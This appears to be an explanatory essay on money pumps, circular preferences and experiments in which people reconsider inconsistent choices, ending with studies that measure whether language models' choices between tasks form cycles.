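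In this pump, the trader offers to go away if Mr. S. pays 1 to keep A. If he refuses, the trader will offer to swap A for B at no charge, and if he refuses again, to swap A for C at no charge. Mr. S. again works backwards from the last offer, where he would take C because he prefers it to A. Refusing B would therefore leave him with C, and since he prefers B to C, he would take B. Refusing to pay would then leave him with B, and he would rather have A and be 1 poorer, so he pays. He could have kept the same job for free by refusing all three offers. Because the series ends as soon as he pays, he never has to predict what he would do after a mistake. Gustafsson describes a longer series in which the agent pays more than $1,000,000, provided that adding the same small sum to every option leaves its preferences unchanged.

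Mr. S. pays partly because his self-model is accurate. If he had wrongly believed that he would turn down B and C, he would have refused to pay and ended up with B, which he ranks below A with 1 less. Gustafsson accepts that paying seems rational for someone with these preferences, and concludes that the preferences are irrational.

### Sticking to a plan

Mr. S. could also decide at the start to say no three times, and then do it. Philosophers call this resolute choice, and Edward McClennen is its best-known defender. A resolute agent carries out its plan even when it would have chosen differently without the plan.

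Gustafsson objects that resolute choice looks less attractive once someone explains how it works. If Mr. S. still prefers C to A when the last offer comes, then by refusing he knowingly picks the job he likes less. If making the plan changes his preferences so that he now likes A best, he has escaped the pump by giving up his circular preferences, which, according to the money-pump argument, he should do. He might instead make himself unable to accept, but that is an extra option the original problem did not include, and the trader could make it expensive.

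Mr. S. might care about keeping to his plans, or about not being exploited, for its own sake, which would make A and "A, having kept to my plan" different outcomes for him. Gustafsson thinks caring about this would be irrational too. By the last offer, Mr. S. can no longer lose money to the trader, and he preferred C to A even when he made the plan, so caring about the plan at that point is like finishing a bad meal because one has paid for it.

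The objection to choosing against one's preferences is less decisive than it looks. In *Choosing Well* (2023), Chrisoula Andreou argues that rational agents sometimes have to do so. Thoma (2024), in *Preferences: What We Can and Can't Do with Them*, largely agrees and points out that an agent with circular preferences sometimes has no alternative. If the head of department offered all three contracts at once, Mr. S. would have to take a job he likes less than one of the others. If that is acceptable in a single choice, it is hard to see why it should be unacceptable at the end of a series.

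Whether Mr. S. can keep to his plan matters more to his interests than whether keeping to it would be rational. If he does keep to it, he ends up with A and all his money. He gives up C at the last offer, but taking C would have meant giving up B.

### The self-torturer

The self-torturer in Quinn's *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990) has a circle of preferences with a thousand steps. He earns $10,000 each time he turns up the dial on his pain device, and every week he may try out different settings for free before deciding whether to advance. However carefully he compares his present setting with the next, he will find no difference in comfort, so he prefers the higher setting and the extra money (White, 2017).

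Quinn's self-torturer reaches the top of the dial without a trader to lead him there, and once there he would gladly give all the money back. Quinn thinks most of us are in a similar position, because we like to eat but also care about our appearance, and no single dessert makes a visible difference, though a thousand do.

Foresight can keep him away from the top of the dial, but where he stops can depend on settings he would never reach. Suppose he accepts any increase of fewer than 150 settings for the money that comes with it, and rejects any increase of 150 or more. From any setting above 850, he would continue to 1,000. At 850 he would stop, because going on would mean ending up 150 settings higher. From 701 to 849 he would continue to 850, and at 700 he would stop. By the same reasoning, he would stop at 550, 400, 250 and 100. Starting from 0, he therefore goes to 100 and stops with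 $1 million. But if the dial ran to 1,050, his stopping points would include 150 and 0, so he would never start and would miss out on the $1 million.

Quinn's advice was to choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and stick to it, but when the self-torturer gets there, he will still prefer to take one more step. Andreou defends stopping by pointing out that the self-torturer regards some settings as good and others as terrible, as well as comparing them with each other. The boundaries between these categories are vague, so no single step clearly takes him from a good setting to a worse kind. Andreou still holds that a series of choices should not leave him with a worse kind of outcome than he could have had.

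Thoma thinks his preferences alone may rule out the top of the dial. She uses a rule on which option A "covers" option B if the agent prefers A to B and also prefers A to everything B is preferred to. A setting with mild pain and a lot of money should cover a setting with agonising pain, so he should not end up in agony. The rule can leave many settings open, which seems right for someone who has no single best place to stop.

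### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Mr. S. and the self-torturer are inventions, but psychologists have found real people whose answers would let a trader take their money. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) used pairs of bets that pay about the same on average. One pair had a safe bet, with a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and a long shot, with a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The safe bet is worth 0.99 × 4 − 0.01 × 1 = $3.95 on average, and the long shot 0.33 × 16 − 0.67 × 2 = $3.94. Participants first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. Later they priced the bets one at a time.

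People often put a higher price on the bet they had rejected, especially when they had chosen the safe bet, so their prices and choices did not reflect the same preferences.

| | Participants | Price they named | Safe bet chosen, long shot priced higher | Long shot chosen, safe bet priced higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary bets, 6 pairs | 173 | Lowest selling price | 83% | 6% |
| Imaginary bets, 49 pairs | 66 | Highest buying price | 51% | 27% |
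| Real bets, 6 pairs | 14 | Lowest selling price | 56% | 11% |

The fourth column shows the percentage of safe-bet choices that people reversed, and the last column shows the percentage of long-shot choices they reversed. In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 participants reversed every time they had chosen the safe bet.

Carelessness cannot explain this pattern. If people had only made random slips, the two kinds of mismatch should have been about equally common. In the first experiment, people chose the safe bet and priced the long shot higher in 42.5% of all cases, and did the reverse in 3.1%. Indifference between the bets doesn't explain the pattern either, since people reported equally strong preferences whether or not their prices later contradicted their choices.

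In the experiment with real bets, participants made each choice three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before the last, binding one. A roulette wheel determined the experimenter's offer for each bet. Participants sold the bet for that amount if it was at least their asking price, and otherwise they played it. Asking too much could lose them a good sale and asking too little could make them sell too cheaply, so they did best by naming exactly what the bet was worth to them. Their prices still often contradicted their choices.

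Lichtenstein and Slovic think people price an attractive bet by starting from the amount they could win and then adjusting downwards, but not far enough. The adjustment matters much more for the long shot than for the safe bet, which nearly always pays. In the first experiment, people asked on average $3.56 more for long shots than those bets would pay, and 7 cents less for safe bets. People don't have this starting point when they choose between bets. Across the 49 pairs, people put a higher price on the long shot when its prize was larger, but the size of the prize had no effect on how often they chose it. One participant said that pricing and choosing had given him "two different perspectives on the problem".

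Someone who made average errors on the pair above would price the long shot at 3.94 + 3.56 = $7.50 and the safe bet at 3.95 − 0.07 = $3.88. A trader could exploit this by selling him the long shot for $7.50, letting him swap it for the safe bet, which he prefers, and buying the safe bet back for $3.88. The trader would then have both bets again and a profit of $3.62. Lichtenstein and Slovic described such a series of trades to participants who stood by their answers even after hearing that the answers conflicted, and some of them then changed their answers.

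This pump assumes that people would buy a bet at their selling price, but they usually would not. When Lichtenstein and Slovic asked for buying prices, people no longer overpriced the long shots. But someone who already owns the long shot can lose money without buying anything. He swaps it for the safe bet and sells that for $3.88, though he would not have sold the long shot for less than $7.50.

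The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that the reversals came from flaws in the psychologists' methods. They repeated the experiment with tighter controls, and in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) they reported that the reversals persisted. Economists then proposed several explanations, but according to *Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?*, later experiments contradicted them.

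Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, traded against people whose preferences reversed. After repeated losses, participants reversed less often. Auctions with immediate feedback can have a similar effect. In one set of experiments, people reversed in the first round, but by the fifth their bids generally agreed with their choices. So people can learn to avoid this mistake when they can see that it keeps costing them money, but someone who sells a house or settles a lawsuit once in ten years doesn't get that repeated feedback.

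Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman, in *The causes of preference reversal* (1990), concluded that the reversals happen mainly because people overprice long shots. Asking for a price in dollars makes people give more weight to the dollars they could win. They also concluded that violations of transitivity could not adequately explain the reversals, so these results do not show that people have circular preferences like Mr. S.'s. People's preferences are still inconsistent, because they depend on how someone asks, and a trader who can ask both ways can profit from that.

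### Whether a circle is a reason to change

Someone could object that Mr. S. has not clearly lost anything. He paid 1 three times, each time for a job he thought was worth more than the payment. An observer who compares the start with the finish sees a loss of 3, but Mr. S. can compare each step with the one before and see three improvements. If his rankings conflict, it is unclear why he should trust the one that makes him look foolish over the others. Calling the result worse seems to require an overall ranking, which he lacks.

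Mr. S.'s preferences still form a circle when the loss is included among the options. He prefers A to A with 1 less, A with 1 less to B, B to C, and C to A, so for every option there is another he prefers. Thoma discusses a permissive rule on which any option in such a circle is acceptable, as long as nothing outside the circle is preferred to it. This rule permits him to choose A with 1 less, and so to pay for what he already has.

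The best reply is that nobody needs to know how Mr. S. should rank the jobs. Any ranking that values money puts A with the money above A without it (the poorer A), whichever job it puts first. Thoma's covering rule gives the same result from his present preferences. He prefers A to the poorer A and to B, the only option that the poorer A beats, so A covers the poorer A. C does not cover A, even though he prefers C to A, because A beats B and C does not. The rule therefore excludes paying for A but permits any of the three jobs.

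This reply works only if Mr. S. wants the money. Gustafsson accepts that it is not irrational to lose money one does not care about, and that the trader would then have to charge him something else. If Mr. S. wants money but still prefers A with less of it, Thoma would say that his preference is mistaken. People usually form a preference between two options by weighing their features, and that preference can misrepresent what they care about.

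Even if a money pump would cause a real loss, an agent may never encounter one. Gustafsson considers this irrelevant because he is arguing that circular preferences are irrational, not that they are likely to do harm. But it matters to whether an agent acts against its own interests. If Mr. S. never meets a cynical head of department, he may have circular preferences all his life and lose nothing. Lichtenstein and Slovic make a similar point about people who price bets by a rough method. The method saves effort, and bets outside the laboratory aren't designed to expose its errors.

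An agent that does face such trades has a good reason to stop making them, but if it can stick to a plan, it can stop without giving up its circular preferences. If it would rather have consistent preferences, the money pump doesn't determine which ones it should adopt. On the forum LessWrong, the writer niplav proposes changing as few rankings as possible. Mr. S. needs to reverse only one, and any of the three would do. He will like A best if he reverses his preference for C over A, B best if he reverses A over B, and C best if he reverses B over C. To choose among these changes, he has to decide how much a title is worth to him in dollars.

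## Do people correct their inconsistent choices when shown them?

Mr. S. could escape his circle by reversing one of his rankings. The statistician Leonard Savage, who helped found the modern theory of rational choice, did something similar with a puzzle by the French economist Maurice Allais. The puzzle's first choice is between $500,000 for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of $500,000 and a 10% chance of $2,500,000. Like many people, Savage at first preferred the certain $500,000 in the first choice and the 10% chance of $2,500,000 in the second.

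Savage then pictured the gambles as 100 numbered lottery tickets. Whichever option he takes, 89 of the tickets pay $500,000 in the first choice and nothing in the second. Only the other 11 tickets can make a difference, and both choices offer the same two options on them, either $500,000 on all 11 or $2,500,000 on ten and nothing on one. Savage concluded that he should choose the same way both times, and switched to the 11% chance of $500,000 in the second choice. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, quote his comment that he had "corrected an error" and test whether other people see their own choices that way.

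### Six rules of consistent choice

Economists base expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk, on rules like the one Savage applied. Nielsen and Rehbeck studied six of these rules.

| Rule | What it requires | Choices that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | If you pick A over B and B over C, you pick A over C. | Mr. S.'s rankings of the three jobs |
| Irrelevant alternatives | If you pick A from A, B and C, you also pick A when only A and B are available. | You take a 20% chance of $10 over a 40% chance of $6 and a 20% chance of $7. Without the $7 option, you take the 40% chance of $6. |
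| Repetition | You give the same answer when the same question comes up again. | You pick A over B, and ten minutes later B over A. |
| Dominance | If A gives you at least as good a chance as B of winning more than any given sum, and a better chance for some sum, you pick A. | You take a 38% chance of €9 over a 42% chance of €9, when both come with a 20% chance of €30. |
| Independence | If you pick A over B, you also pick a half chance of A over a half chance of B (or any other equal chance), as long as the rest of the two gambles is the same. | You take $10 for certain over an 80% chance of $15, but a 40% chance of $15 over a 50% chance of $10. |
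| Branch independence | If two gambles share an outcome with the same probability, replacing it with another outcome in both doesn't change your choice. | Savage's first answers |

Someone can break dominance, independence or branch independence and still have consistent preferences, as long as she ranks every gamble in a fixed order. Savage's first answers, for example, fit a stable ranking in which certainty has a special value. But someone who breaks transitivity, irrelevant alternatives or repetition has no single stable ranking, unless she is indifferent between the options.

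### Accepting a rule, breaking it and seeing the conflict

Nielsen and Rehbeck's 110 subjects, mostly students at Ohio State University, first saw the rules as diagrams in which coloured circles stood for unknown lotteries. For each rule, they decided whether to have a computer apply it for them or to choose for themselves, and the decision could affect their pay. If a subject accepted transitivity and then picked lottery A over B and B over C, the computer would pick A over C for her.

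The researchers also included six control rules that required the opposite of the standard ones, such as picking C over A after picking A over B and B over C. People who accepted rules only to please the experimenters or save effort should have accepted these too. But subjects accepted the standard rules about 85% of the time and the control rules about 10% of the time.

The subjects then made 33 choices between lotteries with prizes of up to $30. The questions came from earlier studies in which people often broke the rules. Those who had accepted a rule broke it 30% of the time, and those who had declined it broke it 24% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. The people who accepted a rule did not necessarily have a mistaken self-model, since someone may let a rule choose for her because she doubts that she would follow it on her own.

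In the last stage, subjects saw each conflict between a rule they had accepted and their lottery choices. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was. The revised decisions could also determine their pay.

| Rule | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit the rule | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict | Changed choices to fit the control rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
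| Repetition | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% | 43% of 7 |
| Irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% | 14% of 42 |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% | 0% of 22 |
| Branch independence | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% | 25% of 8 |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% | 24% of 29 |
| Dominance | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% | 44% of 16 |
| All six | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% | 20% of 124 |

(In the few remaining cases, people changed both the rule and their choices, or changed their choices in a way that still broke the rule.)

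Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that people often regard their violations as mistakes. When subjects resolved a conflict with a standard rule, they changed their choices 79% of the time and otherwise dropped the rule. With the control rules, they changed their choices only 36% of the time. The overall figure of 47% depends heavily on dominance, which accounts for 194 of the 468 conflicts. Weighting each rule equally would raise it to 57%.

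How often people corrected their choices varied with the rule they had broken. They corrected most of the choices that no single ranking of the options could produce, but only about a third of those that broke independence or dominance.

Some of the people who left a conflict alone may just have been tired. Subjects left 31% of conflicts unresolved at their first opportunity to revise and 40% at their last. In another version, which charged subjects $1 to choose for themselves, they accepted more rules and so had more conflicts to consider. The share they left unresolved in that version rose from 33% at the first opportunity to 65% at the last.

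### Which corrections hold up

People sometimes changed their choices to fit even a control rule, so part of the 47% may reflect people going along with any rule they were shown. *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reanalysed the data to separate this tendency from agreement with the standard rules. It examined each rule separately and kept people with many violations from counting more than others. Transitivity and irrelevant alternatives were the only standard rules for which people clearly changed their choices more often to fit the rule than to fit its opposite.

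This result means very little for repetition. People changed their choices in 79% of conflicts with that rule, the highest rate for any rule, but so few had accepted the control rule that there were only seven conflicts for comparison. The result for independence is more convincing because Nielsen and Rehbeck had also tested that rule online with 500 people, who changed their choices in 31% of conflicts with independence and 31% of conflicts with its opposite.

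Bayle and colleagues then ran a new experiment on irrelevant alternatives with 451 people online. On average, participants corrected 21% of their violations of the standard rule and 7% of their violations of the control rule. This confirms that people correct more violations of the standard rule, but the comparable figures in the original laboratory study were higher, at 71% and 17%. The online participants left most of their violations uncorrected even though the standard rule is one of those with the best support. But 51% of the participants had also accepted the control rule, which almost nobody would want to follow, so many had probably misunderstood the rules or paid little attention.

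Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may correct fewer violations of independence, branch independence and dominance because these rules involve mixtures of lotteries and are harder to understand. They also suggest that people may simply reject independence. When someone keeps both of her conflicting choices, this shows what she wants on reflection if she understands why they conflict. If she doesn't, we still don't know what she would want once she did.

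In Nielsen and Rehbeck's online study, participants with below-average scores on a test of careful reasoning changed their choices to fit the independence rule in 36% of conflicts and dropped the rule in 17%. Those with above-average scores changed their choices in 27% and dropped the rule in 30%. Participants who changed their choices made their first click after 28 seconds, compared with 41 seconds for those who dropped the rule. These results are the opposite of what we would expect if more thought made independence more attractive. But the slower participants may have been confused, and Nielsen and Rehbeck warn against reading much into these correlations.

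### Good reasons to break a rule

Abstract rules are easy to agree with. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) object in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* that Nielsen and Rehbeck's diagrams made the logic of each rule clear but gave no reason to break it. The control rules, which prescribed the opposite, did not give one either, because someone can have a good reason to make an exception to a rule without wanting to do the opposite every time.

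In 1974, the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people choices like Savage's, then showed them arguments for and against answering as he eventually did. Few people changed their answers. In a second experiment, people read the arguments before choosing. They rated the argument against the independence rule as more convincing, but most then made choices in the Allais problem that fitted the rule.

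The first of these studies had only 29 participants, who made hypothetical choices. Humphrey and Kruse repeated it to modern standards in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom Now?* (2024). They showed participants statements challenging their specific choices, then let them revise those choices. Bayle and colleagues report that violations of independence again persisted.

In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) instead changed Nielsen and Rehbeck's design to reveal one reason for breaking a rule. In one question, a computer draws a number from 1 to 100, and the subject chooses which of two lotteries will determine her payment.

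| Number drawn | 1–18 | 19–38 | 39–80 | 81–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery A | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery B | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries give a 20% chance of €30, but A gives a 42% chance of €9 and B only 38%. The dominance rule therefore requires her to take A, which pays €9.78 on average, compared with €9.42 for B. But if she takes A and the number is above 80, she gets nothing and knows that B would have paid €30. If she takes B, she can miss out on at most €21.

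If her regret grows with the square of the amount she misses out on, her expected regret is 0.18 × 9² + 0.20 × 30² = 195 if she takes A, and 0.20 × 21² + 0.42 × 9² = 122 if she takes B. She may reasonably think that avoiding the extra regret is worth 36 cents. If so, the dominance rule leaves out something she cares about, because it is based only on money.

Herweg and colleagues ran the main experiment with 237 people, mostly students, in Bonn. They tested transitivity, dominance, branch independence and a rule that people should treat two lotteries with the same odds alike. They left out the control rules and let everyone reconsider every rule and choice, whether or not they conflicted. People accepted the rules less often than in the American study, with acceptance ranging from 40% for branch independence to 83% for dominance.

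The researchers counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up accepting the rule and making choices that fitted it. They counted it as intentional if she ended up declining the rule and still breaking it. With four rules and 237 people, there were 948 cases. In 59% of them the person never broke the rule, and in 16% her behaviour was hard to interpret. The remaining 25% were clear violations, of which about 70% were intentional.

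Three design differences could explain why this result differs so much from Nielsen and Rehbeck's, and Herweg and colleagues tested two of them. The most important was whether the analysis counted people who had declined a rule at the start. Excluding them lowered the share of clear violations that were intentional by around 30 percentage points for every rule, from 73% to 43% for transitivity and from 45% to 13% for dominance.

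Making regret visible mattered much less. Another 112 people saw the lotteries as plain lists of prizes and probabilities, which did not show what the other lottery would have paid for the same number. The intentional share was similar for the three rules they broke. (Nobody broke dominance, since the lists made the better lottery obvious. With the payments lined up by number, 52% of people had broken it at least once.)

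Herweg and colleagues left out the control rules, which may have made the standard rules look less attractive. But they also redrew the diagrams and called the rules "choice assistants", so the lower acceptance rates could have several causes. Nobody has separately tested the effect of leaving out the control rules.

The 70% figure probably overstates how many violations people had thought through and decided to keep. In about 71% of the intentional cases, the person had declined the rule at the start and did not change her mind. Some of these people presumably disagreed with the rule, so it makes sense to include this group. But others might have declined it because they like to make their own choices, or because they expected to follow it anyway. If one of them then broke the rule by accident and clicked through the final screens, the researchers would have counted her violation as intentional.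 If she had accepted the rule and clicked through in the same way, they would have classified her violation as unclear, not as a mistake.

### Retirement plans described in two ways

Without presenting any rules, Benjamin and colleagues asked 596 Cornell students to imagine investing for retirement and choose between plans that would give them different amounts to spend each year. The same choice came up several times in different forms. One version might show a plan in two stages, with a 50% chance of a good result at each, and another might show only the overall 25% chance of two good results.

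The researchers then put a student's two answers side by side and asked whether the situations were different enough to justify different choices. If her choices formed a circle, they asked whether she would like to rank the options. They also showed students many pairs of answers that already agreed, to find out how often people change an answer just because someone asks about it.

Of these students, 237 came back for a second session two to four weeks later. Over the two sessions, they revised 46% of their conflicting answers to agree, but changed only 1.9% of the answers that already agreed. They removed 73% of the circles. Conflicts between different versions of a choice fell from 22.4% of the possible number at the start to 8.4% at the end, and circles fell from 38.1% to 5.3%.

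The students saw only their own answers, so the appeal of a neat diagram cannot explain these results. But the wording of the question may have led them to think they should be consistent. They read that they had chosen one plan in one question "but" the other in another, and Benjamin and colleagues recommend using "and" instead in future studies. The students also received the same payment whatever they chose.

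One kind of conflict was about as common at the end (14.2%) as at the start (13.9%). Some students chose differently between two investments depending on whether they had given up a safe plan to reach that choice. A student who has given up a guaranteed income may compare every later result with it, much as the person in Bonn compares her lottery with the one she didn't take. But Benjamin and colleagues tested one model of such comparisons, which predicted that these students would take more risks, and found that about as many took fewer risks as took more.

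### Correcting a preference or forming a new one

A student who revises her answers until they agree may have discovered what she wanted all along, or may have formed a new preference because someone pointed out a conflict. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, think economists too readily assume the first. They criticise the practice of treating inconsistent choices as errors and trying to work out what the person would have chosen without those errors. In their view, this assumes that everyone has an inner rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts its choices.

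In one experiment, some students received a coffee mug and said how much money they would accept for it. Others said how much money they would want instead of receiving a mug. Both groups were choosing between a mug and cash. The median value was $7.12 for students who already had the mug and $3.12 for those who did not. It seems irrational for the value to depend on whether a student already has the mug, but that does not make either figure the correct one.

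Better reasoning might not make people's choices consistent. Infante and colleagues imagine a man named Joe, who is more likely to take a cream cake in a cafeteria when it is at the front of the counter. They then suppose that he has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and all published information, and ask whether the cake's position would still affect his choice. He could know everything about cake and his own habits and still find the cake more tempting at the front. If so, correcting his errors of reasoning would not give him a consistent preference about cake.

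The revision experiments have a similar problem, because people can correct an inconsistency in more than one way. Savage changed his answer to the second choice, but he could also have made his answers agree by taking the gamble in the first. Someone who breaks the rule of irrelevant alternatives can correct this by taking either the 20% chance of $10 both times or the 40% chance of $6 both times. Since either change would satisfy the rule, making one of them cannot show that she has found a preference she already had.

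When Benjamin and colleagues asked students why they had revised their answers, 46% of the responses were that they had made a mistake at first, and 38% were "Answering all of these questions made me change what I want". The researchers interpret the second response as a sign that students had come to understand their preferences better, although taken literally it describes a new preference.

If reflection uncovers preferences that people already have, the same person should reach similar answers on different occasions. Among students who saw the same amounts of money in both sessions, held a few weeks apart, 72.5% of initial choices and 77.7% of revised choices matched across the sessions. This is some evidence that the students were moving towards stable preferences, but the increase is small, and more than a fifth of their revised choices still differed.

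The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied to Infante and colleagues that economists don't need to believe in an inner agent. As Benjamin and colleagues quote him, a purified preference is an account of "what matters most to this flesh-and-blood individual", which the person can accept or dispute. On this view, it doesn't matter much whether a preference existed before the experiment. The sheltered monk might come to love gardening over a summer, and that new preference would still be his own. Likewise, when a student sees that two of her answers conflict and decides which to keep, the resulting preference is hers.

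This seems to be the best reply, and it justifies showing people their conflicts and letting them decide. It justifies correcting their choices for them only if they want something whichever way they resolve the conflict. Infante and colleagues accept that such cases exist. For example, when two companies sell the same electricity at different prices, we can reasonably assume that a customer who pays more has made a mistake. The woman who paid for twenty swaps and ended up with her original reservation made a similar mistake. But we have no comparable reason to tell the owner of a mug that it is worth $3.12.

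Hausman's reply is also less helpful when the result depends on how people reflect. Many people revise a choice that breaks independence if they have accepted the rule in the abstract, but few do so after reading arguments on both sides. Both are reasonable ways to reflect, so many people may have no single reflective preference about independence. The evidence on transitivity is more consistent. Tversky found in 1969 that students often made circular choices but endorsed transitivity when he pointed out the circles. Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects and the Cornell students removed most of their circular choices. The Bonn experiment is an exception, though mistakes still slightly outnumbered intentional violations among people who had first accepted the rule.

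None of these experiments tracked people's decisions outside the laboratory. Benjamin and colleagues suggest checking whether people's later investments match their revised choices. If people went back to their original choices once real money was involved, it would be hard to argue that they really wanted the revised ones.

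## Language models choosing between tasks

The Cornell students chose between imaginary retirement plans, so their choices had no consequences for them. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues had 20 language models choose between tasks and then carry out the ones they chose.

In each trial, a model chose between two options, A and B, presented in random order. It had to write its choice on the first line and then start on that option. In one experiment, the options were questions to answer. The researchers selected 180 questions from the website Quora, 20 in each of nine categories, such as explaining a concept or giving relationship advice. They added 20 "leisure" questions, which they made by letting models choose what to write about and then having Llama 3.3 70B invent a question for each text to answer.

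In a second experiment, the models chose between professional tasks from GDPval, an OpenAI collection, with 20 tasks from each of nine sectors. They then started on the task they had picked, not knowing that the researchers would cut them off after 300 tokens, or roughly 200 words. In a third experiment, they chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task.

Nearly every model chose the leisure questions most often, and all 20 tended to avoid product recommendations and ethical judgments. In the third experiment, models were usually more likely to pick the shorter version of a task when it was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors.

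### Counting circles

To find circular choices, Wang and colleagues looked at sets of three options that a model had compared in all three pairs. If a model picks a question about fungi over one about a broken printer, the printer over a wedding, and the wedding over the fungi, the three form a cycle. The cycle rate is the share of these sets that form a cycle. The researchers paired the first question in each category only with the first question in each other category, the second only with the second, and so on. This produced 20 groups of ten questions, with 900 pairs and 2,400 sets of three for each model.

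A model that chose by coin toss would produce a cycle in a quarter of the sets, because two of the eight possible combinations of answers are circular. But a model with a consistent ranking can also produce cycles if its choices are partly random. Suppose it ranks X above Y above Z and follows that ranking 90% of the time for each pair. The chance of a cycle is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If it follows the ranking 99% of the time, the chance is about 1%. The number of cycles therefore doesn't distinguish Mr. S., who would give the same circular answers every time, from a model that chooses partly at random and has no circular preferences.

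The researchers measured the strength of preferences separately. They gave each option a score, like a chess rating, so that the difference between two options' scores determines how likely the model is to pick one option over the other. A difference of 400 points means odds of ten to one in favor of the higher-scoring option. The strength of a model's preferences is the average distance between these probabilities and one half. For example, if the probabilities for three pairs are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, the distances are 0.4, 0.2 and 0, and the strength is 0.2.

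More capable models had fewer cycles and stronger preferences. On the questions, a standard index of capability correlated at −0.67 with the logarithm of the cycle rate and at 0.51 with preference strength. These two trends are partly the same finding, since a model that follows its ranking more reliably will produce fewer accidental cycles.

Some of the cycles came from the order of the options in the prompt. Several models strongly favoured whichever option came first, or whichever came second. The fitted scores include a separate number for this bias, which can be used to calculate how often a model would pick the first of two options it otherwise likes equally.

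| | Picks the first question | Picks the first work task |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94% | over 99% |
| Mistral Large | 20% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 52% |

The habit of picking the first option affects the cycle count but not the measure of strength. A model that always picks the first option will choose in circles as often as one that chooses by coin flip, because the options appear in random order.

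When Wang and colleagues removed the models that would pick their favoured position about 76% of the time or more, the correlation between capability and cycles on the questions weakened to −0.60 among the remaining 14 models. A correlation based only on the models' rank order weakened to −0.43, which could be due to chance. On the work tasks, the correlation was −0.25 among the remaining 13 models, too weak to distinguish from no trend. With all 20 models, the work-task correlation had been between −0.41 and −0.63 on six other measures of capability.

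The habit of choosing by position was less than half as strong, on average, in models that could reason before answering. Most of the more capable models in the study reasoned first, so some of their apparent gain in consistency may come from reading both options properly before choosing.

### No preference, or an inconsistent one

Wang and colleagues consider the results for all 20 models more representative. They regard circular choices as incoherent whether the cause is a habit of always picking the same position or conflicting preferences. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), however, argue in *Utility Engineering* that this habit is how models express indifference when a prompt forces them to choose.

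Mazeika and colleagues give the example of GPT-4o choosing between a car and $3,000. It picked whichever option came first. It took the money in both orders when they raised the sum to $10,000, and the car in both orders when they lowered it to $1,000. They also found that a single ranking predicted models' other choices better if they averaged the answers from both orders, which counts always picking the first option as a tie.

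If the options are tied, the habit is harmless. A woman who likes two flats equally can take the first on the list and still have consistent preferences. But a slight improvement to one option should break the tie. An agent that is indifferent between a car and $3,000 should take $3,100 over the car, and the car over $2,900.

Suppose instead that the model picks whichever option is listed first at all three prices. It has $3,100, and a trader offers it the car as option A or keeping its money as option B. It picks A. He then offers it $2,900 as option A or keeping the car as option B, and it picks A again. The model has lost $200, although it would surely have refused to swap $3,100 for $2,900 directly. It has a gap in its preferences where it should have a tie, and the trader can exploit that gap because he controls the order of the options.

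Mazeika and colleagues report amounts that are too far apart to show which of these describes GPT-4o. A gap would also make averaging over both orders look like an improvement, because a gap also produces evenly split answers.

For some models in the task experiments, indifference between the options doesn't seem to explain the effect of position. According to the fitted formula, Llama 3.3 70B would choose the first of two work tasks 89% of the time even if it ranked that task 600 points below the second. This assumes that position adds the same advantage in every comparison, which may not be true. Some models also didn't favour the same position throughout. Mistral Large favoured the second question but the first work task.

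So a habit of choosing by position can mean either thing, and a cycle rate isn't enough to tell which. A better test would repeat each comparison in both orders while gradually improving one option. The smallest improvement that overrides the habit would show how much a trader could take from the model.

### Outcomes, portfolios and penalties

The main experiments in *Utility Engineering* tested stated preferences. Mazeika and colleagues asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, drawing on 500 descriptions such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They typically asked each question ten times, presenting the outcomes in both orders. The cycle rate fell sharply as models grew, to below 1% in the largest. These choices were hypothetical, but the trend matches the one on the Quora questions, where models had to write the answers. An earlier experiment,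 in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025), found that ten Llama models also mostly avoided circular choices. The exceptions were all versions trained to chat or follow instructions.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, came closer to separating circular preferences from random choices. They had twelve models choose between investments that differed in expected return and risk. A language model scores every possible next word, then picks one at random, with higher-scoring words more likely to be picked. In openly available models, Buchanan and Foster could read those scores directly, so the random draw did not affect their results.

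The rankings were transitive or very nearly transitive. But moving an investment to another place in the list could change the value a model gave it, and adding a third, clearly worse investment could change how strongly the model preferred one of the other two. These shifts reversed a choice only when the model was close to indifferent. The results fit Mazeika and colleagues' account fairly well, at least for simple options with two numerical features.

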